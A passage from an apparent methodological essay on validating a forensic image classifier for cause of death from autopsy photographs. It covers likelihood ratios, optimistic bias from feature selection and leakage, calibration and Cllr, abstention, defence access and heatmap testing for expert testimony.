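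Forensic scientists disagree about how uniform such testing should be. Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025), in *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, favour methods calibrated and validated under casework conditions. *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023), on voice comparison, rejects the idea that validity can be demonstrated in only one way and offers competency tests of the human expert as one alternative. That may be reasonable for an expert, who can compare only a limited number of voices, but it is hard to justify for software, which can process thousands of test cases.

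### Likelihood ratios from the published results

The class table in *DRDarkNet* gives two percentages for each cause of death: the share of true cases that the program found and the share of its labels that were correct. Together with the class sizes, these determine the underlying counts. For gunshot wounds, the program found 725 of 761 true cases and raised 43 false alarms among the 3,493 other photographs. The likelihood ratio of the answer "gunshot" is therefore

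(725 / 761) / (43 / 3,493) = 0.953 / 0.0123 ≈ 77

The program gave this answer about 77 times as often for gunshot wounds as for the other injuries. The same calculation works for all six answers. The last column gives a 95% range that accounts only for chance variation in the false alarms and treats the photographs as independent.

| Answer | True cases found | False alarms | Likelihood ratio | Range |
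|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crush | 1,802 of 1,808 | 33 of 2,446 | 74 | 53–107 |
| Choking | 313 of 327 | 14 of 3,927 | 270 | 160–490 |
| Stabbing | 922 of 977 | 45 of 3,277 | 69 | 51–94 |
| Gunshot | 725 of 761 | 43 of 3,493 | 77 | 57–107 |
| Burns | 227 of 254 | 12 of 4,000 | 300 | 170–580 |
| Drowning | 115 of 127 | 3 of 4,127 | 1,250 | 430–6,000 |

"Drowning" looks like by far the strongest evidence, but its figure depends on just three false alarms. If the program averaged 8.8 false alarms in tests of this size, about one test in 40 would still show three or fewer. If it averaged only 0.62, about one test in 40 would show three or more. Dividing by the false-alarm rates that correspond to these two averages gives the ends of the range.

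The ratio also depends on which alternative gunshot is compared with. A court is more likely to ask whether a wound came from a bullet or a knife than from a bullet or any of five other causes. The class table doesn't show how many of the 43 false alarms were stab wounds. If all of them were, the ratio for gunshot against stabbing would be (725 / 761) / (43 / 977), or about 22.

A likelihood ratio isn't the probability that the answer is right. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, sets out how a judge or jury should in principle use it:

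odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

In the *DRDarkNet* collection, 18% of the photographs show gunshot wounds, and 94% of the "gunshot" answers were right. If only one in 100 photographs at another mortuary showed a gunshot wound, the same likelihood ratio of 77 would give odds of 77 × 1/99, or about 0.78, after a "gunshot" answer. That is a probability of 44%. An expert who said the odds were 77 to 1 would be committing the prosecutor's fallacy, which Cuellar describes as treating the likelihood ratio as the final odds. She recommends that experts report the ratio and leave the prior odds to the judge or jury.

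*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* lists as an advantage of likelihood ratios that they don't depend on how common the hypothesis is. This is true for two fixed alternatives, such as gunshot and stabbing, but only partly true when "gunshot" is compared with everything else, because the ratio can change with the mix of other injuries. More than half of the other photographs here show crush injuries, so a mortuary with more stabbings could get a different ratio.

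Experts often express likelihood ratios in words, which can mislead. On the scale that Cuellar describes, a ratio of 50 is "moderate" support, 500 is "moderately strong" and 5,000 is "strong". *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes a pair of faces for which most examiners chose "strong support", although the calculated ratio was about 27. The paper also places "strong" at 10,000 to 1,000,000 on what is meant to be the same scale as Cuellar's. An expert who uses such a word should also give the number.

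### Why these figures are optimistic

Two things may have raised all the ratios in the table: leakage between photographs of the same body, and the way the developers chose the features, the numbers that describe each photograph. As the paper describes it, the developers selected the features using the true cause of death for every photograph, and only then started cross-validation. The photographs used to test the program had therefore already helped to choose its features.

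Selecting features before cross-validation can make pure noise look accurate. Suppose there are ten photographs with two possible causes of death, each described by 1,000 features set by coin toss. By chance, about 11 of those features will match the true cause in at least nine of the ten photographs. A classifier that uses only those 11 will get excellent cross-validation results. Such close matches are much less likely by chance across 4,254 photographs, so the effect in *DRDarkNet* is probably far smaller. The developers could avoid it by repeating the selection in each round of cross-validation, using only the training photographs.

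Keeping the best of 28 results has a similar effect. Suppose 28 classifiers each had a true accuracy of 96% and made their errors independently. On 4,254 photographs, each measured accuracy would typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points, and the best of the 28 would on average be about 0.6 points too high, or roughly 25 photographs, compared with 150 reported errors. The 28 results in *DRDarkNet* share photographs and components, so the actual gain from luck is probably smaller. But the developers also used these photographs to choose among about 30 types of classifier and to compare four feature lengths, which could increase it.

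Leakage between photographs of the same body may well be the largest of these problems, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate its size. The developers could deal with all of these problems by freezing the program and then testing it once on a fresh set of cases.

### No errors in 300 cases

A program that makes no errors on fresh test cases may still make errors on later ones. If its true error rate is p, the probability that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program with a 1% error rate would therefore have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of getting 300 cases right. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 cases without an error show only that the error rate is below about 1%.

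As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of independent cases. If the 300 photographs came from 60 bodies, and the classifier was either right about every photograph of a body or wrong about every one, the limit would be about 5%.

The same arithmetic limits the likelihood ratio that an expert can defend. Even if a program finds every gunshot wound, a ratio of 1,000 requires a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%. To support that rate, developers would have to test the program on about 3,000 independent cases of death from other causes without a single false alarm. Few institutes could supply that many cases, so most would have to pool theirs with other institutes or report a lower ratio.

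### Calibrated scores

Assigning a ratio of 77 to every "gunshot" answer treats an obvious wound and a doubtful one alike. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* criticises ratios based on reported conclusions on similar grounds. It argues that researchers should decide which ratio they need and then find the data, instead of defining the ratio to suit the data they have.

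Using the classifier's score instead of its label would help. As an invented example, suppose that 600 of the 725 correct "gunshot" answers and five of the 43 false alarms had a high score. A high-scoring answer would then have a likelihood ratio of about 550, and a low-scoring one about 15. The overall figure of 77 would be far too low for some wounds and far too high for others.

The raw score isn't enough, because a score of 70% for "gunshot" need not mean that the classifier is right 70% of the time. Developers have to calibrate it by using cases with known answers to learn how often each score occurs under each hypothesis. Calibration and validation need separate data, as in the voice comparisons that Durán and colleagues describe. For a wound classifier, this would mean using separate bodies for training, calibration and validation. The approach isn't new to the study of human remains.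 In *Calculation of likelihood ratios for inference of biological sex*, Morrison explains how to get likelihood ratios from statistical models that forensic anthropologists already use on skeletal measurements.

A popular measure of the result is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, define it as

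Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) where H₁ is true + mean of log₂(1 + LR) where H₂ is true]

Here H₁ and H₂ are the two hypotheses, and LR is the ratio that the system reported for each test case. A perfect system scores 0. A system that always reports a ratio of 1, and so gives no information, scores 1. Misleading ratios raise the score more when they are more extreme. If H₂ is true, a ratio of 2 adds log₂(3), or 1.6, to the second sum, whereas a ratio of 100 adds 6.7.

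For example, the counts for gunshot wounds give a ratio of 77 for a "gunshot" answer and about 1/21 for any other answer. Suppose an overconfident expert reported 10,000 and 1/10,000 instead.

| Ratio reported for "gunshot" | Ratio reported for any other answer | Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | 1/21 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The overconfident expert's Cllr is twice as high, although the classifier's answers are the same. Of that Cllr, 0.19 comes from imperfect discrimination, because the program confuses some wounds, and the other 0.21 comes from poor calibration. Accuracy would be 98% in both rows, so it would not reveal the exaggeration.

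A Cllr value does not establish whether a system is good enough. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications and found values from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.66 for face comparison. They caution that the choice of test data may explain more of this variation than the choice of method. Cllr also treats misleading evidence as equally bad whichever hypothesis it supports, but a criminal court might not. A validation study should therefore publish the likelihood ratios, or at least their distribution under each hypothesis.

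### When the tool should decline to answer

*DRDarkNet* always outputs one of six causes of death, and would do so even for a victim of poisoning or a photograph of an unmarked arm. Its developers plan to add estimates of uncertainty, which would let it flag answers with low confidence. But a classifier can give a high score to a picture unlike anything in its training data, so the tests should include deaths from other causes, unusual injuries and photographs too poor to use.

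A test might use 900 photographs of the six familiar causes and 100 of others. Suppose the tool declines to answer for 90 of the familiar photographs and 80 of the unfamiliar ones. If it gets 16 of the remaining 810 familiar photographs wrong, its developers could report an error rate of 2%. But if it also gets the remaining 20 unfamiliar photographs wrong, 36 of its 830 answers are wrong, or 4.3%. The developers should publish the number of refusals next to the error rate, because a tool can achieve a very low error rate by declining every difficult case.

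A refusal can also be evidence. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains that one can calculate a likelihood ratio for an inconclusive decision. If a tool declines to classify 15% of gunshot wounds and 5% of stab wounds, a refusal is three times as likely for a gunshot wound as for a stab wound.

Examiners should record every photograph they run through the classifier, including those for which it gave no answer. Otherwise, someone could keep trying photographs until one produces the desired answer. If each photograph of a stab wound has a 4% chance of being classified as "gunshot", and the errors are independent, the chance of getting at least one "gunshot" result from five photographs is 18%.

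### What the defence needs

Swofford and Champod recommend that developers make the program, its source code and the validation data public. If the code has to stay secret, they consider it even more important that others can run the program. They also discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Imwinkelried that if the defence shows the validation left out an important condition, the manufacturer could choose either to hand over the code or to let the defence test the program under that condition. For a deep network, the test would usually reveal more than reading the code would.

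Autopsy photographs are a harder problem because institutes cannot simply publish them. The *DRDarkNet* data are available only on request because of ethical restrictions. Fingerprint research offers a partial solution. *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation* (Ramos, Haraksim and Meuwly, 2016) provides the ratios behind a validation report. Developers of a wound classifier could similarly publish one row per photograph, with an anonymous case number, the true cause, the classifier's score, the camera, the lighting and the part of the body. A defence expert could then calculate the error rate for badly lit neck wounds, for example, without seeing the photographs. To test a condition the developers overlooked, the expert would still need the program and suitable photographs.

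### What a heatmap would have to show

None of the evidence described so far requires a heatmap, and a classifier supported by all of it could be useful without one. An institute that wants to include a heatmap in a forensic report needs separate evidence about the heatmap.

First, the heatmap has to be computed on the model that gives the answer. When the answer is decided by vote, an occlusion map could meet this requirement if it recorded changes in a calibrated score or in the number of votes, not just in the winning class.

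The method should then pass a randomisation test and a test with a known answer on this type of network. For the second test, the developers could repeat the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues with a version of their own classifier that cannot use the bottom of the picture.

The heatmap should also predict which edits to the image change the classifier's answer. Replacing the marked area with realistic uninjured skin should change the answer more often than replacing an equal area elsewhere, including a fixed patch in the centre. If replacing the marked area changed 120 of 200 answers and replacing the central patch changed 118, the heatmap would add almost nothing to what we already know from the fact that photographers centre the wound.

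Finally, the heatmap has to help examiners notice when the classifier is wrong. The natural test is a randomised trial in which forensic pathologists judge the classifier's answers, with half of the pathologists seeing the heatmap. The trial needs many wrong answers. With an error rate of 3.5%, 50 ordinary cases would contain about two, and the radiologists in the study by Senoner and colleagues saw only about five. If pathologists reject half of the wrong answers without a heatmap, the trial would need about 390 judgements of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60%. Twenty pathologists per group could provide these by judging about 20 wrong answers each. In practice the trial would need somewhat more, because judgements by the same person are not independent.

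A trial with many mistakes may make the pathologists more suspicious than they would be at work, so the researchers should compare the two groups and not treat either rejection rate as typical. They should also count how many correct answers each group rejects, because a heatmap that made people doubt every answer would pass a test that counted only the errors caught.

### Development, examination and testimony

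How much of this evidence an institute needs depends on what it uses the heatmap for. A developer looking for shortcuts can start with an imperfect map. If it highlights the sheet under several bodies, she can change the sheet and rerun the classifier, and if the lead is false, she loses an afternoon. But a set of maps without a suspicious patch doesn't show that the classifier has no shortcuts.

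A map that guides an examiner can affect a decision, so it should meet all four conditions. It also matters when the examiner sees the algorithm's output. Swofford and Champod distinguish six levels of reliance on an algorithm, from none to complete automation. At level 2, the examiner forms an opinion first and must then check it against the algorithm, with written rules for resolving conflicts. At level 3, the examiner sees the output before forming an opinion. Level 2 seems better for a wound classifier, because a red patch is less likely to influence where a pathologist looks if she has already recorded what she sees. Swofford and Champod also call for training, competency tests and continued monitoring, which should include a new check whenever the software changes.

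If the pathologist and the classifier both judge the same photograph, their conclusions are not independent evidence. Suppose her opinion has a likelihood ratio of 20 and the classifier's answer has one of 77. Multiplying them to get 1,540 assumes that their errors are independent, but a stab wound that looks like a gunshot wound may mislead both. In the extreme case, where the classifier always agrees with her, its answer adds nothing and the combined ratio remains 20. The validation study should therefore measure how often the classifier is right when the pathologist is wrong.

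ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 5* (2025) says that examiners must not report more than the available information supports. Reports should state known limitations or say that information about them is available. *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting* adds that experts should address significant sources of uncertainty but need not discuss every one. For a classifier, a report could give the program's version, the two hypotheses, the likelihood ratio with its range, the number of independent test cases and any important differences between those cases and the photograph being examined.

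If the expert includes a heatmap, she should explain what the colours measure and report how the method did in the tests. She should not say that the program "recognised the ligature mark" because the heatmap is red at the neck. A method that is right on average can still be wrong about one photograph, so she should also test it by editing the photograph in the case. She could then report, "The likelihood ratio for choking fell from 200 to 3 when I replaced the mark with unmarked skin, but stayed above 150 when I replaced an equal area of skin beside the mark." The defence can check this by repeating the edits.
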